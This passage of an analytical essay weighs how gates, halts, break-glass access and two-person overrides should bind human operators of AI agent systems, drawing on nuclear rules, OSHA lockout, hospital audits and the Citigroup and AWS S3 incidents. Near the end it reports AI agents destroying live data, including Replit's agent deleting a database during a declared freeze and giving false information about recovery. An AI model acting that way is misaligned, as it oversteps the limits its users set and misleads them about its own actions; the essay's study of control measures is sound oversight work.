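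The retailer's gate is based on a very poor model of what the administrator wants. Its limit of 500 records per command applies whether the command deletes records or restores them. The reasoning of Milli and colleagues implies that such a machine should usually give way. Unlike their robot, the gate blocks an order without substituting an action of its own, so a mistaken refusal causes only a delay. That delay may be tolerable at a retailer, but not in an emergency where damage grows by the minute.

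Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that its understanding is incomplete. It obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and records how often its own method would have led it to follow the human's first order. If the method would have disobeyed that order too often, the robot keeps obeying. A company could similarly let administrators work normally for a month while the gate records what it would have blocked. If most of those commands were sound, the rule needs changing before it becomes a hard block. *When Robots Say No* (2025) offers a benchmark for justified refusal, which researchers are still studying.

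### Override at any time

*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) comes closer to stating the position for AI operators. It sets ten requirements for systems that coordinate several AI components. The first, human governance, requires that an authorised operator be able to override the system at any time. Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, also call for ways for humans to intervene.

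Kang and colleagues use "override" narrowly, to mean the ability to halt, modify or reject the system's recommendations, which is not the same as forcing an action past a gate. Under the same requirement, several qualified people must approve actions above a risk threshold, and each human decision must be recorded with its time and the person's credentials. A separate requirement allows exceptions to the system's policies only if they are time-limited, approved beforehand and logged.

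In the framework's hospital example, an AI agent recommends a change to a high-risk drug, and nothing reaches the pharmacy until a clinician approves it in writing. For drugs with a narrow margin between a helpful and a harmful dose, a second clinician must independently review and sign the change. One clinician can therefore stop such a prescription but can't send it alone. Despite the words "at any time", the framework doesn't give operators a general right to bypass every check.

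### Does a right to stop include a right to act?

In the off-switch game, the human can either allow the machine's proposal or switch the machine off. The game does not include anything she does after switching it off. Switching off has a known value of zero, but the value of whatever she does next is uncertain. Being right to halt the agents would not make her repair script any safer. A right to stop a system therefore doesn't by itself imply a right to act on it while it is stopped.

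There is a good argument for giving operators some right to the last word when stopping a system leaves the danger in place. A pilot can't halt an aircraft in mid-air, and a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Someone responsible for either could do very little with only a stop button. The 02:10 halt is a milder case of the same problem.

Nuclear law separates protective action from resuming operation. Paragraph (x) allows a plant to depart from its licence to protect the public, but contains no comparable permission for restarting the plant. The same section of the eCFR requires a senior operator to be present at the plant during recovery from an unplanned shutdown. If the regulations require a plant to shut down after an earthquake, and the plant is subject to the current earthquake rules, it must show the NRC before restarting that the features needed for safe operation have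 suffered no functional damage. The people on site therefore can't restart it on their own judgement, although they may act alone to make it safe.

If the retailer adopted the conditions of paragraph (x), the administrator probably could not run her script during the halt, because customers will not log in for several hours and she has time to call a colleague. Suppose instead that at 02:40 a nightly job will permanently erase the backup of every account missing from the live database. The danger is now immediate, but she should first see whether she can pause that job, which would protect the records without changing anything in the halted database. The conditions would justify running the script on her own authority only if she can't pause the job, and she would have to report it to someone else within the hour. They would still not let her restart the 40 agents, because merging duplicate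 addresses is not urgent.

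## The case for overrides that need a second person and leave a record

The nuclear rule lets one qualified person act first and report afterwards. The third position also requires a colleague to agree beforehand. Hospitals and software companies have built most parts of such a rule, though mainly for patient records and ordinary servers.

### Breaking the glass

*Break-glass access* takes its name from fire alarms that people reach by breaking a pane of glass. It is emergency access that bypasses the normal checks, raises an alarm and leads to a review. At the retailer it might work like this:

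1. At 02:25 the administrator requests permission to write to the customer table during the halt.
2. She gives a reason by entering the number of the incident that the monitor opened at 02:10.
3. The system alerts her two colleagues and the head of security.
4. It gives her account write access to that table, and nothing else, for 30 minutes.
5. At 02:55 the access ends automatically, whether or not she has finished.
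6. Later that week, a colleague compares the commands in the log with the reason she gave.

Many companies keep a few powerful accounts permanently ready for emergencies. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that such accounts often contribute to the incidents they are meant to solve, and attributes a breach at Microsoft to an attacker who used one. It recommends emergency accounts that can do nothing except request temporary rights. Several people must approve each request, and using the account alerts the security team at once. The alert also leaves a message in other people's inboxes, where the administrator can't delete it.

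The reason in step 2 is more useful if a program can check it. At Google, according to Barrett and colleagues, staff attach a bug, ticket or case number to sensitive actions. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, software can confirm that the details belong to the customer in the case. The retailer's gate could similarly check that the incident is still open and concerns the customer table, but it could check very little about a written reason such as "urgent fix".

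Step 4 limits the damage if the request was a mistake. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), a design for health records, restricts emergency access to the smallest set of records relevant to the emergency. By that standard, the administrator should be able to write only the 1,800 missing records. If her access expires halfway through the repair, she has to ask again, which is annoying but alerts her colleagues again.

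People who review overrides need to understand the work. Barrett and colleagues describe how teams at Google can review the past week's break-glass events, or uses of emergency access, at their weekly meeting. Colleagues may notice that someone repeatedly opens a resource they don't need. If a task keeps requiring emergency access, the team can build a safer everyday tool for it. A central group looks for outside attackers, who may leave only one or two odd traces in each team's records.

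A design can include a review that one person can complete alone. In the prototype code of *A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management* (2025), each emergency grant names two doctors and has a reason code and an expiry time. But either doctor, including the one who made the request, can confirm the access until 24 hours after it expires.

Break-glass access also lets people back in when the gate itself breaks and blocks everyone. Barrett and colleagues advise testing it regularly and restricting it to the engineers responsible for keeping the service running. For one kind of network access, they allow break-glass access only from specific rooms with extra locks on the doors.

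### Who has to agree, and how long it takes

Break-glass access doesn't necessarily require a second person's approval, but multi-party authorization does. In a *k of n* rule, *n* people can approve a request, and it goes ahead once *k* of them do. The person asking should not be one of the *k*. The peer review that Amazon introduced after its outage is a rule of this general kind.

The retailer's administrator would submit the exact script she wants to run. The gate would calculate its hash and show the script to her colleagues. Once enough of them had approved, the gate would run only the script with that hash, so she would have to ask again if she changed a line. Approving general access to the database for half an hour is a weaker check, because the approver doesn't know what she will type. Barrett and colleagues make the same distinction and prefer approvals of narrow actions where possible.

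Approvers also have to be awake. If each of the *n* approvers answers the phone with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least *k* of them is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. Suppose *p* is 0.6 in the middle of the night. With two colleagues, the administrator reaches at least one 84% of the time, but both only 36% of the time. With five possible approvers, she reaches at least two 91% of the time. A company that wants two approvals at night therefore needs a larger pool of approvers, or a rota that pays someone to answer.

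*Enforced delay* slows an override without requiring anyone's approval. The system announces the request and carries it out after, say, 30 minutes unless somebody cancels it. In that time, the administrator may notice her own mistake, or see the alert and cancel a request that an intruder made with her password. But the override goes ahead if nobody cancels it, so if everyone is asleep the intruder only has to wait. A halt should never have such a delay, since the agents would keep deleting records until it took effect.

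### When a second approver is worth the wait

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A share *q* of override requests is justified, and each of these brings a benefit *B*. The rest do harm *H*. If the operator can override freely, the average result per request is

*qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*.

Under a hard block no override goes ahead, so the result is 0. A second approver passes a share *a* of the justified requests and a share *b* of the unjustified ones, and asking costs *d* in delay. The average result is then

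*qaB* − (1 − *q*)*bH* − *d*.

Suppose 95% of requests are justified and each produce a benefit of 10, while the other 5% each do harm of 400. The approver passes 98% of the justified requests, and the delay does harm of 0.5.

| Rule | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 400 | −10.5 |
| Hard block | No override goes ahead | 0 |
| Approver passes 20% of unjustified requests | 0.95 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 400 − 0.5 | 4.81 |
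| Approver passes 60% of unjustified requests | 0.95 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.6 × 400 − 0.5 | −3.19 |

Although the operator is right 19 times out of 20, letting her override freely is the worst of the four options because her rare mistakes do so much harm. Requiring a second person's approval makes an override better than none if the approver is careful, but worse than none if the approver is careless. The break-even point is a *b* of about 44%.

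The result is so sensitive to *b* because the unjustified requests, if approved, would lose 20 averaged over all requests (5% of 400), about twice what the justified ones bring. Raising *b* by one percentage point therefore lowers the result by 0.2, while lowering *a* by one point lowers it by less than 0.1. An approver who occasionally refuses a good request does much less damage than one who approves bad ones. If the approver passes everything, the result is −11, which is worse than a free override because the company makes the same mistakes and also loses from the delay.

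Different stakes can reverse this ranking. If an unjustified override does harm *H* of only 10, because it is easy to undo, the free override yields 9 and the careful approver 8.71, so asking isn't worth the delay. The free override also does better if a fault is spreading fast. Suppose *H* is 400 again, but a justified override saves 100 instead of 10, and waiting for the approver does harm of 20. The free override then yields 75 and the careful approver 69.1. The second-person rule therefore makes most sense for overrides that could do serious, lasting harm but can wait a few minutes.

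*q* is fixed in the model, but the rule may change how people behave. An administrator who has to show her script to a colleague may check it more carefully first, or realize while explaining it that she doesn't need it. She may instead check it less carefully because she expects the colleague to find any mistakes. If this loss of care outweighs the other effects, *q* falls and the approver has more bad requests to catch.

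### Why approvers say yes

Haste is the obvious reason for *b* to rise. A colleague woken at 02:30 has to judge a script for a fault she has just heard about, while the person on the phone has spent 20 minutes on it and wants to go ahead. If 95% of requests are justified, a colleague who approves everything unread will be right 95% of the time, and she may go for months without a bad result that would give her a reason to start reading them.

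Barrett and colleagues write that an approval system "is of little value" if people can't say no. Hierarchy makes it harder to refuse, and they give the example of an engineer who is uncomfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, a senior engineer or someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team after the fact, or having someone independent audit a proportion of approvals.

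A second opinion adds little when both people believe the same wrong thing. If the midnight backup is incomplete and both administrators think it is sound, the colleague can compare the script with the backup line by line and find nothing wrong. It would be better for her to check something the script's author hasn't relied on, such as the number of customers in the billing system. Computers can also share a weakness. Barrett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can take over one company workstation may be able to take over several of the same type, and then use them to approve the attacker's request. For very risky operations, they suggest making the requester confirm the request on a separate, better protected phone.

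A large pool of approvers helps at night, but it also makes it easier to keep asking until someone agrees. Suppose five colleagues each approve 20% of unjustified requests, judge independently, and don't know how the others answered. Someone who asks them one after another will get approval for 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of unjustified requests. That is well above the 44% at which a hard block becomes better, even though each colleague is as careful as the good approver in the table. If every approver can see earlier refusals, the later ones at least know that somebody had doubts. Requiring two approvals would cut the share of unjustified requests that pass to 4% if the two colleagues judge independently, but the figure could stay near 20% if they share the same mistaken belief.

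A company probably doesn't know its own *b*, but it could estimate it by occasionally sending approvers test requests that contain a known mistake and would change nothing if approved, then counting how many they approve. If they approve more than half, adding another approver from the same group is unlikely to help much.

### One person to stop, two to lift

An *asymmetric rule* lets one person halt the system but requires two to agree before anyone lifts the halt. The usual reason for the difference is that a needless halt does less harm than lifting a halt too early. A needless halt of the retailer's agents leaves duplicate entries in the database a little longer, whereas if someone lifts a halt too early, the agents may delete another 1,800 records. Requiring two people to agree on a halt would also leave the agents running while the first person looked for the second. If the agents were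 deleting 90 records a minute, they would delete 900 during a ten-minute search.

The rule fits less well where stopping is dangerous, as with software that controls a ventilator. It also makes sabotage easier, because one malicious employee can stop the business until two honest ones restart it. The company can reduce this risk by logging who halted the system and always having two people available to lift a halt, but it can't remove the risk without also making honest halts harder.

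The company has to decide separately whether the administrator may run her repair script during the halt, because the asymmetric rule doesn't settle that. It might let one colleague approve a repair that only restores records but require a fuller inspection before the agents may act again.

### A padlock with a name on it

American factories have long used a rule about who may undo a stop. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, published it in 1989 as *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (29 CFR 1910.147). It applies when workers repair or maintain machines that could injure them by starting unexpectedly. A worker first shuts the machine down, cuts it off from its energy source at a circuit breaker or valve, and fastens a lock there. The lock must identify the worker who applied it. The worker then releases any stored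 energy, such as pressure in a tank, and verifies that the machine is de-energized before starting work.

Locking a stop button would not satisfy the rule, which excludes push buttons and other control-circuit devices from the places where a lock counts. These devices signal the machine to stop without physically cutting off its energy. In software, a halt setting that the harness is supposed to act on is like the button, whereas revoking the agents' database passwords is closer to opening the breaker.

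Under paragraph (e)(3), the employee who applied a lock must be the one who removes it. The paragraph has an exception for an absent worker. Suppose a fitter locks a press at 15:00 and goes home at 17:00 with the key in his pocket, and the night shift needs the press. The employer may have the lock removed only under a specific procedure that it has already written down and trained people to use, and it must be able to show that this is as safe as having the fitter remove the lock himself. The procedure has to include at least these steps:

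- The employer verifies that the fitter is not at the facility.
- It makes all reasonable efforts to contact him and tell him that his lock is off.
- It makes sure he knows this before he resumes work there.

Before the machine starts, someone still has to inspect it for forgotten tools and damaged parts, check that everyone is clear, and tell the affected employees that the lock is off. According to the trade publisher J. J. Keller, OSHA explained in a February 2000 letter that employers don't have to destroy the lock, with bolt cutters or otherwise, and may remove it another way if their procedure is as safe as removal by its owner.

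The exception requires checking that the fitter is absent and telling him afterwards, but it does not require his consent or a second person's signature. Telling him matters because he might otherwise come back in the morning believing that his lock still protects him and reach into a live press.

A single personal lock therefore doesn't follow the asymmetric rule, since the same worker applies and removes it. The rule for groups comes closer because each worker must add a personal lock, like the padlocks IDEC describes for emergency stops. Any one of five workers can then keep the machine off, and all five locks must be removed before it can restart. OSHA doesn't describe this as an asymmetric rule, and the group rule is stricter than requiring two people to agree.

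The fitter can reasonably decide alone when to remove his lock because it protects his own body. The retailer's halt mainly protects customers, who have no way to lock the database themselves. A second administrator is an imperfect substitute for them, but she didn't write the script and isn't the one in a hurry to finish.

The exception would still be useful to the retailer with little change. Suppose a colleague halts the agents at 18:00 and then goes off duty. The log should show her name and her reason. Before two others lift the halt, they should try to reach her, since she may know about a fault they can't see. If they can't reach her, they may go ahead after their own inspection, but they have to tell her before she next works on the system. A monitor triggered the 02:10 halt, so no person owns it. The company would need to name an owner for such halts in advance, probably whoever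 is on duty.

### When a quarter of accesses are exceptions

Hospitals have used emergency overrides on a large scale for years. A doctor may need the record of an unconscious patient from another ward, so many systems let staff open records outside their normal permissions if they give a reason. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that used such exceptions extensively. It found that they were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions, and that the log was too large to audit in practice. *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference* (Haigh, Payne and Epstein, 2007), which covers the conference where the study was presented, reports that the exceptions made up about 25% of accesses and were concentrated in certain wards.

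*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorized themselves to open records, and had opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way. These figures may come from the same research as the others, so they don't necessarily confirm them.

Norway's national auditor later found similar problems elsewhere. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* reports tests in April and May 2014 at four hospital trusts, the largest in each of the country's four health regions. To open the record of a patient who had gone home or was in another department, an employee had to give a reason, and the system opened the record for a limited time. On paper this includes a reason, time-limited rights, expiry and a log. In practice each part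 had a weakness:

- All four trusts' systems accepted any word, or even a single character, as a reason. Staff said that the ready-made reasons fitted their work poorly.
- The time limit ranged from 1 hour in Oslo to 24 hours at the University Hospital of North Norway, where one employee's request also opened the record to other staff.
- Oslo University Hospital had more than 100 million record lookups a year, and St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim carried out about ten log checks a year.

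All four trusts said their log checks were unsuitable for detecting people who snooped in records. At St. Olavs, the known cases were discovered through a specific suspicion or a tip from a patient. Employees at two of the trusts had shared user names and passwords. That habit would also defeat a second-person rule, because anyone who knows a colleague's password can log in as the second person.

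Reviewers can't check this many lookups by hand. If a reviewer spent one minute on each lookup, checking 1% of Oslo's would take almost 17,000 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time jobs. A simulation in the Norwegian thesis *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* also found that a complete audit is unfeasible at a large hospital and that auditing even a few percent is a very large job. Norwegian health-sector guidance, *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, nevertheless says that organisations should follow up every use of self-granted access as a nonconformity, a departure from normal procedure that somebody has to deal with.

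Software can reduce the work of reviewing logs. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million log records in one week, and proposes that a program look for an explanation for each access. For example, an appointment that day would explain why a doctor opened a patient's record. People would examine only the accesses that remained unexplained.

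Better permissions would make many exceptions unnecessary. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) concludes that access should follow the course of a patient's care, because care is unpredictable and fixed rules fit it poorly. If staff need an exception for a quarter of their work, the rule is probably wrong. If administrators at the retailer have to override a gate every night, changing its limit would help more than adding a new approver.

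The hospital figures don't predict how often an AI operator would override a halt. Hospital staff need patients' records all day, whereas a halt should be rare, and opening a record differs from changing a database. The hospitals in these studies also let staff authorize themselves, so the figures don't measure how well second approvers perform. They do give a company reason to keep the emergency route narrow and count how often people use it. One of the four trusts, in Bergen, had a separate emergency category, usually reserved for doctors, and Riksrevisjonen reports that the trust reviewed that category's log every month.

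### A team with one administrator

A small company may have only one person who understands its systems. Giving her a second account doesn't create a second approver, and a two-person rule she can never satisfy is a hard block. The company has to use something else in place of a second approver, and every substitute is weaker in some way.

She could impose a delay on herself. Using the earlier figures, suppose that waiting half an hour reduces the value by 1 and leads her to withdraw half of her unjustified requests. The result is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.5 × 400 − 1 = −1.5, which is better than a free override but worse than a hard block. She would have to withdraw at least 58% of her unjustified requests for the delay to be better than a hard block. She may catch that many when the mistake is a mistyped table name, which she can see when she rereads the command. She is less likely to do so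 when the mistake is a wrong belief about the backup, which she will probably still hold half an hour later.

Someone outside the team could approve the override instead. The owner of the business can recognise his administrator's voice and ask whether the repair can wait until morning, so he would be a reasonable defence against an intruder with her password. He would be almost no defence against a technical error, because he can't judge a repair script. An outside engineer could read the script, though perhaps without knowing why the database is arranged as it is. Paying someone to approve also puts pressure on them to agree. Barrett and colleagues make this point about external auditors, who may want the company to hire them again.

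OSHA's lockout rule exempts work on a plug-in machine if unplugging it controls the hazard and the worker has exclusive control of the plug. Nobody else can start the machine while the worker's hands are in it. A lone administrator may have the same exclusive control over her agents, but her mistakes would mostly hurt customers. Being the only administrator is therefore a better reason to limit what she can do than to exempt her.

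The company can set up her everyday account so that it can't permanently erase records, alter backups or edit the log. Its hosting provider would hold those powers and use them only after a waiting period and a call to the owner. She can also choose repairs that don't need an override. At 02:10 she could copy the 1,800 missing records into a new table and have the login page read from both tables. The halted table would stay as the agents left it, and if her script contained a mistake, she could delete the new table and start again.

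## How trusted people cause harm and what stopped them

Whether an operator should face a gate depends partly on how much harm trusted people do and how much of that harm gates prevent. Most of the published evidence consists of single incidents. An incident at a bank is the best documented, because two regulators investigated it and published detailed findings.

### A $58 million order entered as $444 billion

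On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client's request to sell futures on a world share index left Citigroup's London broker with an exposure to hedge. A trader decided to start by selling $58m of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in Britain's financial markets, a tool that could have worked out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system.

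The system accepted an order's size as either a sum of money or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created orders to sell 349 different stocks, worth $444bn in total.

The trader did check the total, in a field that normally multiplies the units by a benchmark price. The outside source of that price was down, so the system had substituted −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen displayed the correct total.

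At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible. Most were soft blocks, and the trader could either override all of these at once or cancel the whole basket of orders. The trader overrode them without scrolling down. A warning at the bottom of the list was about the basket's total value, which exceeded a soft limit of $100m, but it omitted the figure because market data was missing. A second pop-up then showed a total of about $196bn, and the trader clicked "OK".

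A trading algorithm began selling the shares in small portions, which it would have spread over the day. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk screen, expecting a positive position of about $1.1bn, and found a negative one of $800m that was growing quickly. The trader tried several times to cancel the order and succeeded at 09:10:30. By then the bank had sold $1.4bn of shares, 24 times the intended amount. The mistake cost the bank $48m.

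The FCA fined the broker £27.8m. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, fined it a further £33.9m, bringing the total to £61.6m. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling.

The trader did not administer the order system and so was not an operator in the sense used here. But the bank trusted the trader to move large sums by typing a command, and an administrator could easily make the same mistake.

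### What the blocks stopped

The FCA traces the orders through the bank's systems:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| Cancelled by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Passed to the algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |

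The last two values fall $1.4bn short of $189bn. That equals the amount sold, which probably explains the gap.

In its public summary, the FCA credits the bank's controls with blocking $255bn. Limits on size stopped only $248bn of that, or 56% of the basket, before it reached the trading system. The other $7bn was in seven orders that failed because data was missing and some markets were closed for the holiday. The $196bn in the second pop-up was what remained after the size limits, and it still included those seven orders.

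The regulators also count the hard blocks differently. The FCA counts two types of limit, one cancelling any order worth more than $2bn and the other any order for more than 200 million shares, which together cancelled 58 orders. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks among the 711 warnings. Neither regulator explains the difference, but seven of the 58 orders could have exceeded both limits and produced two warnings each. Adding the seven orders that the trading system later refused also gives 65, but the PRA was counting warnings in a pop-up that appeared before those refusals.

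Four automatic checks suspended another $163bn of orders during the selling. The bank's monitoring desks held the authority to release suspended orders. This resembles binding (c), under which an operator can't lift a halt alone.

The bank's monitoring failed. The staff who normally watched these orders were on leave. The desk covering for them received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. A third team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The PRA notes that the monitoring screen linked the alerts to a single desk and trader. The bank therefore had something close to (d), a record of who did what, but nobody acted on it in time.

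The trader was the first to find the mistake and also stopped it. This supports letting an operator halt a system without anyone's permission. If a monitoring desk had needed to agree to the cancellation, the selling would probably have gone on longer.

### The limit that New York had

The London desk's hard blocks on value and quantity applied to each order separately. The 349 orders averaged about $1.3bn each, below the $2bn limit, and most of them passed. The retailer's agents got past their 500-record limit in much the same way.

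Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4bn. The mistaken basket was 111 times that size, so the block would have cancelled all 349 orders before any reached the trading system. The intended order of $58m was less than 2% of the limit. The bank added the same block in London eleven days after the incident. It had already cut the limit for a single order from $2bn to $250m.

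The London desk lacked another hard block that the bank used elsewhere. Orders sent directly to an exchange could not exceed 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but orders sent through the algorithms had no such hard limit. The FCA concludes that applying the hard limit to both routes would also have cancelled the entire basket. Checking only one of the two routes was a failure of complete mediation.

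The FCA's claim about the New York block assumes that the block could have calculated the total, which the soft block on total value could not do that morning. The system did have a total, since the second pop-up showed one, but a hard block that relied on the same missing data as the soft block would have helped only if it blocked by default when the data was missing.

A $4bn limit is also loose. It would have allowed a $3.9bn basket, 67 times what the trader intended. To catch mistakes of that size, the desk would still depend on someone reading the soft warning at $100m.

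Binding (a) would have mattered most of the four, provided the check measured the total effect of an action. The trader's orders already passed through a gate, but it lacked the one limit suited to catching this mistake.

### Warnings that people dismiss and limits that they change

An earlier incident on the same London desk suggests why an experienced trader might click past 711 warnings. In November 2020 a faulty software update put price limits on trades that should not have had them. A pop-up warned about this, and the trader closed it. The bank suffered only a minor loss. According to the PRA, the trader indicated that this pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and limit prices. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, an analysis of the two notices by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the design may have trained traders to dismiss warnings.

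The bank could have discovered this habit by looking at how often people overrode the soft blocks. Its internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether such overrides in its European region were appropriate. They named two systems, including the order system from the 2022 incident. Three months after that report, an audit of the bank's business in this type of trading tested 31 controls, 28 of them manual, and rated 61% of the 31 effective.

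In a different system, which produced automatic price quotes for clients, traders changed the limit itself. Between January 2020 and February 2021, they changed the maximum size of a quote about 985 times without the approval that the bank's policy required, because they did not know they needed it. They raised the maximum in 31 of those cases. The PRA does not report any loss from these changes, and the rest may well have been harmless. But if the person facing a limit can raise it, the limit is in practice a soft block. Linklaters advises setting up permissions so that staff can't relax a limit without authorization, which is more reliable than training them not to.

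These traders were more like operators than the trader who entered the $444bn basket, because they could change a control on a running system. Binding (a) would have covered them only if changes to the gate also had to pass a check. Somebody has to maintain the gate, so a company could easily overlook this when it puts its administrators behind the same gate as its agents.

Authorized changes can also weaken a gate. One of the four checks that suspended orders in 2022 did so when a share's price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. At 5%, the check would have suspended more of the orders. To avoid this problem, a temporary change to a limit could expire automatically, as some emergency access does.

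Another failure at the bank began in January 2021, when its technology team acted on a reasonable request to switch off some duplicate checks in one system. A software bug also switched off the check for repeated orders. That May the system began sending orders for one share at about 600 a second, and it generated more than a million before an IT team stopped it by hand, with a trading desk's approval. The exchange noticed the problem first. The bank's monitoring staff received no alert because the alerts came from the check that was off. If the retailer relies on its gate to report dangerous commands, switching off the gate will also remove the warning, so the retailer needs a monitor that works independently of the gate.

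### One mistyped command at Amazon

On 28 February 2017, much of Amazon's S3 storage service in Northern Virginia stopped working for over four hours. Many websites and other Amazon services kept their files there. According to Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an authorized employee investigating a slow billing system was following an established procedure to remove a few servers. The employee entered part of the command incorrectly and removed more servers than intended.

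Some of those servers supported the index that located every stored object in the region. Without enough of them, the index needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. The mistake happened at 09:37 Pacific time, and the service was back to normal at 13:54.

AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below the minimum capacity it needs. This hard block depends on the capacity that would remain after a command. If a subsystem has 100 servers and needs 80, an employee can remove 20 in one command or in 20 separate ones, but the tool blocks the removal of a 21st.

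The retailer could set a similar minimum for its customer table. An hourly limit of 500 deletions would still let agents delete 400 records an hour all night, or 3,200 in eight hours. If the gate also refused any deletion that would leave the table more than 1,000 records smaller than at midnight, it would stop them in the third hour. It would also block a legitimate purge of old accounts, so staff would need a way to approve one.

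This is the clearest case for (a). The employee had the right permissions and followed the right procedure, so a check of identity or authority would have let the command through. Logging didn't prevent the outage either. A second person might have noticed the mistake if the tool had shown which servers the command would remove, but probably not if it had shown only the text of the command. AWS wrote its account soon after the outage, so it doesn't cover whether the minimum has since stopped anyone.

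For the first two hours of the outage, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public dashboard, because the program for updating it relied on S3. A kill switch could fail in the same way if its control panel runs on the system it is supposed to stop.

### What follows if Amazon is right about Kiro

Amazon's Kiro outage of December 2025 became public when the Financial Times reported it in February 2026. According to Reuters, the newspaper described at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected its cloud division is entirely false. It says the December event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that the region was in mainland China.

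Gizmodo accepts Amazon's defence that a person could have caused the same outage, but points out that an AI agent caused this one. That matters for judging Kiro, but not for deciding whether to gate people, because binding (a) would have covered the engineer's role on either account.

Amazon's new peer review covers "production access", but a colleague who approves access may not know that the engineer's role has excessive permissions. The 2017 limit on server capacity avoided this problem because it applied to the effect of each command. A similar rule could block the deletion of any environment that customers were using.

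In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website and app had several outages within a week. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents that originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents. CNBC reported that the reference later disappeared from the document. Amazon says only one of the outages involved AI tools. In that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems allowed the mistake to have a broader impact than it should have.

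If this account is accurate, a gate that checked only AI agents would have missed the mistake, because a person carried out the AI tool's bad advice under a human login. Companies that let AI advise their administrators will probably see more of these cases, and a gate that exempts people would not catch them.

### A freeze that the database did not enforce

Replit sells a service that builds software from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025 its AI agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, during a "code and action freeze" he had declared. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent also gave Lemkin false information about whether he could recover the database, which he later restored from a backup. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the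 data was real but the application was a demonstration, and that he lost about 100 hours of work.

The freeze appears to have been an instruction to the agent, with nothing outside the model to enforce it. Heise reports that Replit used one database at the time for previews, testing and the live application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began giving the live application a separate database and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and talk. The Stack quotes Masad as saying that separating the databases should prevent this kind of failure "categorically".

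Lemkin issued no bad command, so neither (a) nor (c) would have helped. A halt enforced by the database would have prevented the deletion. If it refused changes from every account, it would also have bound Lemkin, which is (b), but refusing changes from the agent's account alone would have been enough, as long as the agent had no other way in. The case therefore supports a halt outside the model but gives little support for applying it to people.

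Replit's staff did contribute to the harm by designing a system in which the agent's workspace and the live data were the same. None of the four bindings deals with a bad design that its owners have approved. Separating the databases applies the principle of least privilege by removing the dangerous permission altogether. According to Replit's documentation, the current system automatically creates a separate live database when a user publishes an application, provided the development database contains data. Users with an older type of development database get this protection only if they create the live database themselves from the publishing settings.

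### The engineer who let the agent do everything

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to update a website when the tool deleted the live version, including a database of years of course data. Nolan attributes the deletion to a small mistake in setting up a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support.

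He later wrote that he had relied too much on the agent. He had let it both make the changes and carry them out, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. Claude Code has settings that make it ask the user before it acts, but Nolan reports that some programmers prefer to give it more freedom because this saves time.

Grigorev was much like a company's only administrator. He made the setup mistake, chose how closely to supervise the agent, and needed no colleague's approval. Requiring his own commands to pass the agent's checks would have done little, because he could turn those checks off. The same is true of (c) if the operator owns the switch. A delay on permanent deletions, enforced by the hosting provider, would have protected him better because he could not have removed it from his laptop. Recovery limited the damage. Lemkin had a backup too, and in both cases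 a gate would mainly have saved time and worry.

### How often do operators make such mistakes?

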